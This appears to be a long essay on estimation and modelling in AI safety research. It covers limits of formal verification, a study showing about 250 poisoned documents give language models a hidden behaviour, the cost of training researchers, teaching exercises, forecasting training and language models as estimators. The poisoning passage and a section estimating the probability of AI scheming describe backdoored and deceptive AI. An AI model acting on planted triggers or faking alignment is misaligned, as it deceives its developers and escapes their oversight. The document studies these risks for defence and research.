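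The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model it depends on. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model in enough detail. He also doubted that anyone could measure the starting conditions such a model needs.

Suppose we want to prove that no molecule an AI designs will harm people. Biologists have simulated a bacterial cell with about 500 genes, while a human body has around 30 trillion cells, each far more complex. If the proof has to simulate a body cell by cell, the simulation would have to be at least 13 orders of magnitude larger, and no plausible growth in computing power would make that possible soon.

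This gap would close if a proof didn't need so much detail. Proponents argue that a world model can be approximate as long as it accounts for its own uncertainty. For example, to guarantee that an AI never overloads a power line, an engineer needs to know the line's capacity and the highest possible demand, but not what each household will do. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help build the models and find the proofs, which are usually much easier to check than to find. Dickson doubts that AI will become good enough at this before the dangers arrive.

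The reply works well for power grids but less well for biology, where nobody knows how to set a limit that excludes every harmful molecule and still allows useful drugs. A cautious model can always guarantee safety by ruling out every action, so anyone starting on this agenda should take one realistic system and measure how much useful activity remains after the proof rules out everything that might cause harm. The agenda looks feasible for narrow, well-understood machines, but a general guarantee that an AI will not harm people would need much simpler models of people than anyone has.

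### Data poisoning: a check that misled

The check can also go wrong when researchers misjudge how the requirement grows. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to give the model a hidden behaviour. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under this assumption they would be harder to attack.

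Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. About 250 were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean data. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length, so the old assumption overstated the number required by a factor of about 600.

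Somebody who relied on the old assumption could have given defences against poisoning a low priority for large models, or chosen the wrong defence. Suppose they planned to inspect a random sample of the training documents and could always recognise a planted one. If 0.1% of documents are planted, then by the 3/p rule, 3,000 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With 250 planted documents in the 13-billion-parameter model's data, the same chance takes nearly 2 million inspections, and ten times as much data would require ten times as many. The plan is therefore easily workable under the old assumption, but probably not when only 250 documents are planted.

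The same caution applies to the new result, because today's largest models are much bigger than 13 billion parameters and these tests mostly used simple behaviours that are easy to measure. Further training on clean data also weakened the hidden behaviour somewhat. A constant number of documents is now a better assumption than a constant share, but applying it to larger models is still an extrapolation. The experiment shows why it is useful to measure a requirement at several model sizes, since a test at a single size can't distinguish a fixed number from a fixed percentage.

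### What it costs to produce a researcher

Funders use similar arithmetic to decide whether to pay for research or for the training of new researchers. AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into project teams for a few weeks. Its organisers paid the research firm Arb, whose directors are alumni of the camp, $10,000 to assess it. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, looked up the careers of 101 past participants. Twenty-one of them had published work on AI or AI safety only after attending, but most of those 21 already had related research experience. That left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

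Holton and Yagudin therefore assumed that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 people, so

cost per new researcher = yearly cost ÷ (100 × share who become researchers)

This gives a range of $6,000 to $60,000. The headline range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from pairing the low cost with the low share and the high cost with the high share. Using the geometric mean of each input's range gives about $19,000.

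The share of people whose careers the camp changed is the weakest input. Eight people out of 101 is a small sample, so with sampling error alone the true share could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 15%. Deciding whether the camp changed somebody's career also takes judgement. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp did not change the career of any of the roughly 225 participants who did not reply, the share falls to 1.6%, and the cost rises to between $38,000 and $190,000.

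Holton and Yagudin compared their result with the roughly $80,000 it costs to fund a researcher for a year. A commenter from MATS called this a false equivalence, because a funder can't support good researchers unless somebody has trained them. The commenter thought mentors were scarcer than money, in which case the cost in dollars leaves out the most important input. Several researchers have also attended both programmes. If three programmes each spend $20,000 on the same person and each count that person as a success, the real cost is $60,000. Holton and Yagudin agreed that programmes at different stages of a career complement one another, which makes it hard to compare their costs directly.

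The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, tried to measure the value of the research as well. It used a unit called the quality-adjusted research year, a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic of standard relevance. The model multiplies a person's expected years of research by factors including ability, relevance and productivity, and reduces the value of later work by 20% for each year of delay. It then subtracts the research the person would have done without the programme.

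| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: fund a scientist for 1 year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Baseline: fund a PhD student for 5 years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

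One reader asked how a single scientist could do 84 years of research in one year. The model assumes that the funded scientist has ten times the average ability and moves from work of no relevance to a topic ten times as relevant as the standard one. Multiplying these factors gives 100 research years, which small adjustments reduce to 84. If the scientist had only average ability, the baseline would fall from 170 research years per $1 million to 17. The student group would then look eight times better than funding a scientist directly, instead of slightly worse.

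The Center for AI Safety calls most of its inputs first-pass guesses, and says that plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's result by a factor of 1,000. The best programme in the table beats the worst by a factor of only 70. The model is therefore more useful for showing why two funders disagree than for ranking their programmes.

A calculation in the discussion of Arb's assessment shows how much a few assumptions can change such figures. If AI Safety Camp produces one researcher per $30,000 and each works for ten years, $1 million buys 333 research years. Applying the 20% yearly discount and assuming that half of the new researchers become engineers, whose work counts for much less in the model, cuts this to about 75. If they also take three years to enter the field, the total falls below 40.

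### How timelines change the result

The yearly discount rate partly reflects a view about timelines, since work that arrives after advanced AI may be too late to help. The Center for AI Safety justifies its 20% rate mainly by arguing that early research shapes a growing field, but says that shorter timelines would favour a higher rate. The choice of rate matters most for the student group, which includes PhD students who will soon be doing research. The group ranks first among the four programmes at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

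Timelines matter to a technical agenda because they determine how long it has to close a gap. If the number of tests that researchers can run grows tenfold every two years, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes 12 years to close. On a shorter timeline, the agenda fails unless some assumption would make the gap close sooner. Even a long timeline doesn't help if the number of tests needed grows as fast as the number researchers can run. For example, if the number needed depends on the number of user requests, and that also grows tenfold every two years, the gap stays at six orders of magnitude.

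MATS asks its participants how estimates of when advanced AI will arrive should change their priorities. A simple way to answer is to multiply the benefit of each agenda by the probability that there will be enough time to finish it. Suppose one agenda takes 3 years and would reduce the risk by 1%, and another takes 12 years and would reduce it by 5%. The table compares them under two hypothetical timelines.

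| | Chance of at least 3 years | Chance of at least 12 years | Value of the 3-year agenda | Value of the 12-year agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 80% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Long timeline | 95% | 60% | 0.95% | 3% |

The longer agenda is the better choice whenever its chance of finishing in time is more than a fifth of the shorter one's. Two researchers can therefore disagree by many years about when advanced AI is most likely to arrive and still choose the same agenda. The calculation assumes that the longer agenda is worth nothing until it is complete. If its first three years would produce a method that reduces the risk by 0.5%, its value under the short timeline rises to about 0.85% (0.8 × 0.5% plus 0.1 × the remaining 4.5%), slightly more than the shorter agenda's.

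## How the skills are taught, and whether the teaching works

AI safety fellowships and courses teach these methods mostly through short exercises and group discussions. Learners build their own models in some exercises and adjust or criticise someone else's in others. The exercises also differ in whether learners ever find out how wrong they were, since they can check a prediction about a falling ball within a second but may have to wait years to check a forecast of AI takeoff.

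### Predictions that a measurement can check

In autumn 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher and MATS mentor, ran six weeks of online workshops, most of them about an hour long. One participant described the exercises in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. In one, Wentworth set up a curved toy-car track on a table and marked a line on the floor below. Groups of two or three had to decide how far along the line to put a cup so that a metal ball released at the top of the track would land in it on the first try. They could ask him for measurements before choosing a distance, and he then released the ball.

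A simple model gives the distance. If the ball drops a height h on the track, leaves it horizontally and falls a further height H to the floor, then

distance = 2 × √(h × H)

With h at 30 centimetres and H at 75, a ball that slides without friction should land 95 centimetres from the end of the track. A solid ball that rolls puts two sevenths of its energy into spinning, which cuts the distance to 80 centimetres, so a group that forgot the spin would miss the cup by 15 centimetres. Friction and a wobbling track would shorten the distance further. A group that doubts its theory of the track can avoid relying on it by measuring how fast the ball is moving when it leaves.

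*MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022) describes a similar exercise with computer programs. Pairs of learners read through a program and estimate how long each part will take, assuming that the computer does a billion steps a second, and then run it. Suppose one part multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. That takes about two billion additions and multiplications, so the estimate is two seconds. A modern laptop with a good numerical library usually needs less than a tenth of a second, because its processor does many operations at once. The learners find out immediately that their estimate was more than ten times too high, and timing each part separately shows where the error came from.

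Other exercises in the programme are closer to AI safety but have no such check. In one, a participant lists proposals for making advanced AI safe, and the others look for flaws. The first participant revises the proposals, the others look for flaws in the revisions, and so on. Later the group looks for the problems that defeated many different proposals, which Wentworth calls taut constraints. He thinks most newcomers waste years on dead ends, and hopes the exercise will lead them to the central problems sooner. His evidence is a single case, in which Paul Christiano spent years on other approaches, then adopted a similar method and within months reached a problem Wentworth considers central. Wentworth himself judged which approaches were dead ends. When about 15 people tried the exercise in one shared document, many complained that it was unmanageable.

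In another exercise, learners pick a proposal and find its closest real-world analogue. One proposal, debate, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. Jury trials are a close analogue, and Wentworth takes the mistakes that juries make as a bad sign for debate. The participant was inclined to agree, but wanted to hear a good argument for debate first. The participant also found that some proposals had no good analogue. The exercise does at least provide evidence without an experiment. A careful learner would also list how the proposal and its analogue differ. For example, researchers can train AI debaters and test them on thousands of questions with known answers.

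### Estimates in games and tournaments

A class that prepares students for an estimation tournament, such as Nuño Sempere's, can use questions about anything with a published answer, so students can get feedback on dozens of estimates in an afternoon.

In *“Fractal Strategy” workshop report* (2024), LessWrong writer Raemon describes a four-day workshop he ran on making better plans. On the first day, participants played a video game such as *Luck Be a Landlord* and made Fermi calculations about their choices. In that game, the player earns rent from a slot machine and chooses which symbols to add to it. If a symbol pays 2 coins whenever it appears and appears on 80% of spins, it is worth about 16 coins over ten spins, which the player can compare with the alternatives.

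The game shows whether the player made the rent, but luck affects that too, so a player can calculate well and still get a bad result. The simplest change Raemon would make for a future workshop is to drop this part, unless he could find a better way to build on it. He wanted to teach how to estimate the value of real plans, which he called his own weakest skill.

The participants also recorded predictions throughout the four days, including how each exercise would go. Raemon found that most of the immediate benefit came from working out what they would observe if a plan failed, which they did before giving any probabilities. This resembles the previous section's advice to find the assumption that a research agenda depends on.

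### Working with other people's models

In winter 2023–24, MATS ran weekly strategy discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, led by facilitators who included alumni. In the first week, participants read about Cotra's and Davidson's models and discussed which numerical estimates and basic assumptions they disagreed with, and whether those disagreements made their own timelines longer or shorter. They also discussed which variables they would use in a model of their own, and which observations would convince them that advanced AI was less than ten years, five years or six months away.

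The second week included a toy model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several groups could each release a dangerous technology, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.99^n

for n groups. That is about 10% for ten groups and 63% for a hundred. MATS had participants say whether the model's assumptions are plausible. Independence is an obvious one to question, because groups read the same research and can talk to one another.

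Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* (2026) comes from a reading group for strategy fellows in Astra, an AI safety fellowship. Redwood works on the risk of AI systems acting against their developers. The fellows spent the first week on timelines and takeoff. They entered their own values in the web app for the AI Futures Model, shared the resulting median takeoff forecast, and compared the model with others. An optional exercise does the same with Davidson and Houlden's model.

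Comparing medians is most useful if the fellows then find out why theirs differ. Two fellows can start with one's inputs, swap in the other's one at a time, and see which swap changes the forecast most. But a web app lets them change only the inputs, and nobody could have found the interpolation bug in the AI 2027 model that way.

In the second week, fellows estimated the probability of scheming, where an AI pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. They gave one estimate based only on the arguments in a report by Carlsmith and another based on everything they believed. The gap between the two shows how far they trust the arguments. For example, a fellow might think that the arguments imply a 40% chance of scheming, that they have only a 50% chance of being sound, and that the chance of scheming is 5% if they aren't. The fellow's overall estimate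 should then be 22.5%.

Redwood also recommends checking the predictions in its readings against recent evidence, which is probably the best source of feedback in the list. In one exercise, fellows choose between METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's capability index as a measure to extrapolate. A fellow who writes down a forecast for each can compare the forecasts with the next few models within months rather than years.

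Lens Academy adapted the list into a free online course in 2026. The course takes about five hours a week for six weeks, or five days in an intensive version. Lens promised in its announcement to teach strategic reasoning that fellowships don't, although the material comes from a fellowship. It also warned that the course was new and would be unpolished in places.

Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, CS 2881R, spent a session on AI that improves itself. In one model from the session, AI capability (I) and computing power grow together, with computing power increasing at a rate proportional to I^c. Capability explodes if c is above 1, grows exponentially if c equals 1, and grows at a falling percentage rate if c is below 1. This threshold doesn't depend on the weight of computing power in research, which mattered a great deal in the models described earlier because they fixed the number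 of chips. A student who compares the models can see that whether chips limit progress depends on whether AI can also increase the supply of chips.

During the session, a team also tested whether several AI agents could do research tasks better than one. On a task classifying medical data, agents in a branching tree reached 91.6% accuracy, agents around a central coordinator 89.0%, and a single agent 85.4%. But both groups used seven calls to a language model and the single agent used one, so the extra computation may explain the difference. On a more open-ended task, all three did much worse than the team had expected.

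| Exercise | Who builds the model | What checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and cup | Learners | The ball |
| Running time of a program | Learners | The program |
| Summer-camp estimates | Learners | Published figures |
| Calculations in a video game | Learners | The game, with a lot of luck |
| MATS discussions | Mostly other researchers | Other participants |
| Takeoff web apps | Other researchers | Other fellows, and eventually events |
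| Harvard session | The lecturer | An experiment, for one team |

Learners' feedback on questions about AI risk is mostly one another's opinions, which is less clear than the feedback they get on unrelated questions. Teachers could narrow this gap by asking them to estimate quantities about AI that will soon be known, such as the cost of an experiment they are about to run or the score of a model about to be released.

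### What an hour of training did for forecasters

The best evidence that a short course can improve this kind of judgement comes from geopolitical forecasting. Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament, which the Good Judgment Project won. The project's leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and randomly assigned some to training. The questions were typically about events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill somebody in 2013. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reviewed the results for lessons about its own forecasts.

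In the first year, some volunteers learned to build scenarios, which included challenging assumptions and considering the best and worst cases. Others learned probabilistic reasoning. According to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), this course taught them to look for similar past cases, average multiple estimates, and correct common biases. The project later merged the two courses.

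*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6% to 11% over the control group in all four years. In *Better forecasting*, Jason Collins calls this a rare exception, because there is little evidence that directly training people out of their biases improves their decisions.

These percentages refer to the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) gives the example of a forecaster who puts 75% on one of two outcomes. If that outcome occurs, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)², or 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2.

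A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on average, which AI Impacts places near the middle of the tournament. A 10% improvement lowers this to 0.288, the score of a forecaster who is right about 82.6% of the time and whose confidence matches that rate. The training was therefore equivalent to two or three extra correct answers in a hundred, which is a small gain but very good for an hour's work.

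The sample was large enough to detect such a small effect. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* alone covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years, and it also finds that training predicted accuracy. However, trained volunteers made more forecasts per question, so some of the gain may have come from greater effort, though AI Impacts reports that the training also seems to have had a direct effect.

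The result may not carry over to AI safety. Volunteers often tagged their explanations with the training principles they had used, and the only principle significantly linked to better accuracy was comparison with similar past cases. AI takeoff has no past cases, so the best-supported part of the training is the hardest to apply to it. The volunteers also gave probabilities rather than quantities, on questions that had answers within a year.

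AI Impacts accepts that the tournament doesn't directly show whether anyone can predict advanced AI, but thinks its lessons look like general skills. People who did well on some geopolitical questions tended to do well on others, even though the subjects varied widely. In Tetlock's earlier tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, simple trend extrapolations beat every human expert. A trainee could reasonably start with a plain trend and require a good reason for each departure from it, including the bend in the AI 2027 curve.

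### What AI safety trainees report

The published accounts of the AI safety courses and workshops described here give the opinions of participants and organisers but include no control groups.

These opinions are favourable but modest. The participant in Wentworth's programme called it a very good experience and planned to repeat several exercises. Wentworth wrote that people say doing the workshops once is very valuable, but that he had no idea whether the skills last or how often people need to practise. His training period in 2022 lasted only three weeks, and he thought he would need about a year to produce researchers with skills like his own.

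Raemon collected more detailed feedback. Nine people came to his workshop and two dropped out. Participants said they would have paid $800 for it on average, with answers from about $300 to $1,500. They rated it 5.5 on average compared with what they would otherwise have been doing, on a scale where 4 meant about the same and 7 was the maximum. But he had wanted people to find much better plans, and he thinks nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. The ratings show that participants were glad they came, but they don't measure whether anyone got better at estimating.

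Before the workshop, a colleague warned Raemon that deep ways of thinking are very hard to teach, and that people seem either to have them already or to fail to learn them despite great effort. The colleague had more hope for teaching one specific skill that many people lack. Fermi estimation is narrow enough to count as a specific skill. The tournament evidence supports some of the colleague's view. An hour of training gave a small, reliable gain, while the most accurate 2% of forecasters did far better than the average volunteer, and about 70% of them kept that status the following year.

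A trial could settle part of the argument, but it would need far more people than one workshop has. If the standard deviation of scores is 30% of the average score, the trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement at the usual significance level. Testing everybody before and after the course would reduce that number. Several programmes could pool their participants, train half of them a few weeks before the rest, and compare the two halves' log errors on the same questions during the gap.

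### Language models as estimators

Learners can now ask a language model for a Fermi estimate instead of making one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 openly available models on 529 estimation questions. Depending on the model, a single answer was within a factor of about three of the truth on 12% to 34% of questions, and off by more than a factor of 100 on 30% to 63%. All the models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones.

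Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. This is an extreme case of the correlated errors described earlier. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones. When copies of a model discussed their answers, their disagreement fell by 93% but their shared error stayed the same. A learner would therefore have little reason to trust thirty copies that agree more than a single copy.

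Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of one model, but no mixture beat the best single model. The models were small by current standards, and Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning, so the accuracy figures don't apply to the leading systems of 2026.

Language models also give ranges that are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested models on questions from a school science competition in which each answer is a power of ten. The models' 99% confidence ranges contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained it 63% of the time and its 99% ranges 64% of the time, so asking for more confidence hardly changed the result. These were again small models.

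Their correction is simple enough for people to use on their own estimates. The estimator gives a 90% range for each of 99 practice questions with known answers, then records how many orders of magnitude the true answer lies beyond the nearer end of the range, using a negative number if it lies inside. The estimator then extends both ends of every future range by the 90th-lowest of these numbers. This guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of future ranges will contain the true answer, provided that the new questions are like the practice ones, so practising on questions about oil imports can't guarantee good ranges for the speed of AI takeoff.

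Larger models still knew surprisingly little about quantities they couldn't look up. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models for probability distributions over real-world quantities. The models' estimates were about as informative as five random samples from the underlying data. Collecting fifty samples is better when possible, but a model's estimate takes only a few seconds and is useful when no data are available.

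### Language models as graders

A 2025 contest for Fermi models allowed entrants to use AI and used a language model as the judge. The *Fermi Model Competition Evaluation Results* (2025) list surprise as 40% of the score, and relevance, robustness and quality as 20% each. The judge graded each entry several times on each criterion, and the contest averaged the grades.

The winning entry estimated that climate migrants would produce nearly 300,000 extra patents over 30 years, worth about $148 billion. The judge gave it 8, 8 and 7 for surprise, partly because the numbers were so large. In all three robustness assessments, the judge noted that the result depended heavily on the assumption that 15% of migrants would move to centres of innovation. But it didn't compare the estimate with any measured outcome, and a large error could make an entry more surprising.

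If surprise had not counted and the other three criteria had been weighted equally, the runner-up would have won by 8.0 points to 7.8. An entry by niplav, which scored 3.3 for surprise, would have risen from seventh place to a tie for third. One reason to reward surprise is that a model that returns the answer everyone expected may not teach anybody much, but using this scoring for teaching would encourage learners to look for striking conclusions.

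Several grades from one model may share the same mistake, as repeated estimates do. RAND, a policy research organisation, says that existing methods of grading with language models are biased and can disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific or safety-critical fields. A language model can still quickly point out problems in a learner's calculation, such as a missing unit or an unexplained input, but its grade is a poor substitute for checking the result against a known answer.

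People therefore still need their own sense of scale to recognise a bad answer from a machine, like the one that made Muehlhauser reject a figure of a billion new cars a year. It makes sense to write down a rough range before asking the model, and then to look for a second way to reach the answer without it. Learners also still have to choose the question. A model can multiply chips by days instantly, but that doesn't help someone whose research agenda depends on a different quantity.

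### Whether the time should go to experiments

Even granting all this, a sceptic could say that trainees should spend their time running experiments or learning to program. The participant's account of Wentworth's programme offers some support, because it describes a difficulty that more practice at estimation would not have helped with. The task in the second week was to train a small image classifier and analyse the mathematical structure of what it had learned. The participant and some others couldn't get far, and the participant concluded that good research might require this skill. Wentworth replied that many exercises had needed more time, and pointed to lectures on linear algebra for the parts people had found difficult.

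Wentworth also makes a theoretical case for experiments. There are enormously many possible theories and very few are true, so a researcher needs a lot of information to find a good one, and can get it from the physical world with little effort. An experiment that only confirms or refutes a hypothesis yields at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. He therefore prefers experiments that let researchers observe a system and might reveal something they hadn't thought to ask about. But he doesn't think experiments are enough, because there are too many possible ones to run without a theory of where to look.

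The work on data poisoning and sparse autoencoders described earlier also supports the sceptic, because in both cases an experiment was more informative than a calculation.

Estimation takes much less time than the work it can prevent. If checking a research agenda takes 5 hours and the project would take 500, checking breaks even when one check in a hundred stops a hopeless project. Someone who spends 30 hours on a course and then checks six projects has used 60 hours, which is worthwhile if there is at least a 12% chance of preventing one wasted project. This is a good argument for a short course but a weak one for spending months on estimation.

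The calculation leaves out the loss from stopping a good project by mistake. If a successful project is worth ten times the 500 hours that go into it, wrongly stopping one loses 5,000 hours' worth of value and saves 500 hours of work. The net loss of 4,500 hours would cancel the benefit of stopping nine hopeless projects. A researcher who estimates that a project can't work should therefore spend a few days measuring the input that the conclusion depends on before giving it up, which requires being able to run an experiment.
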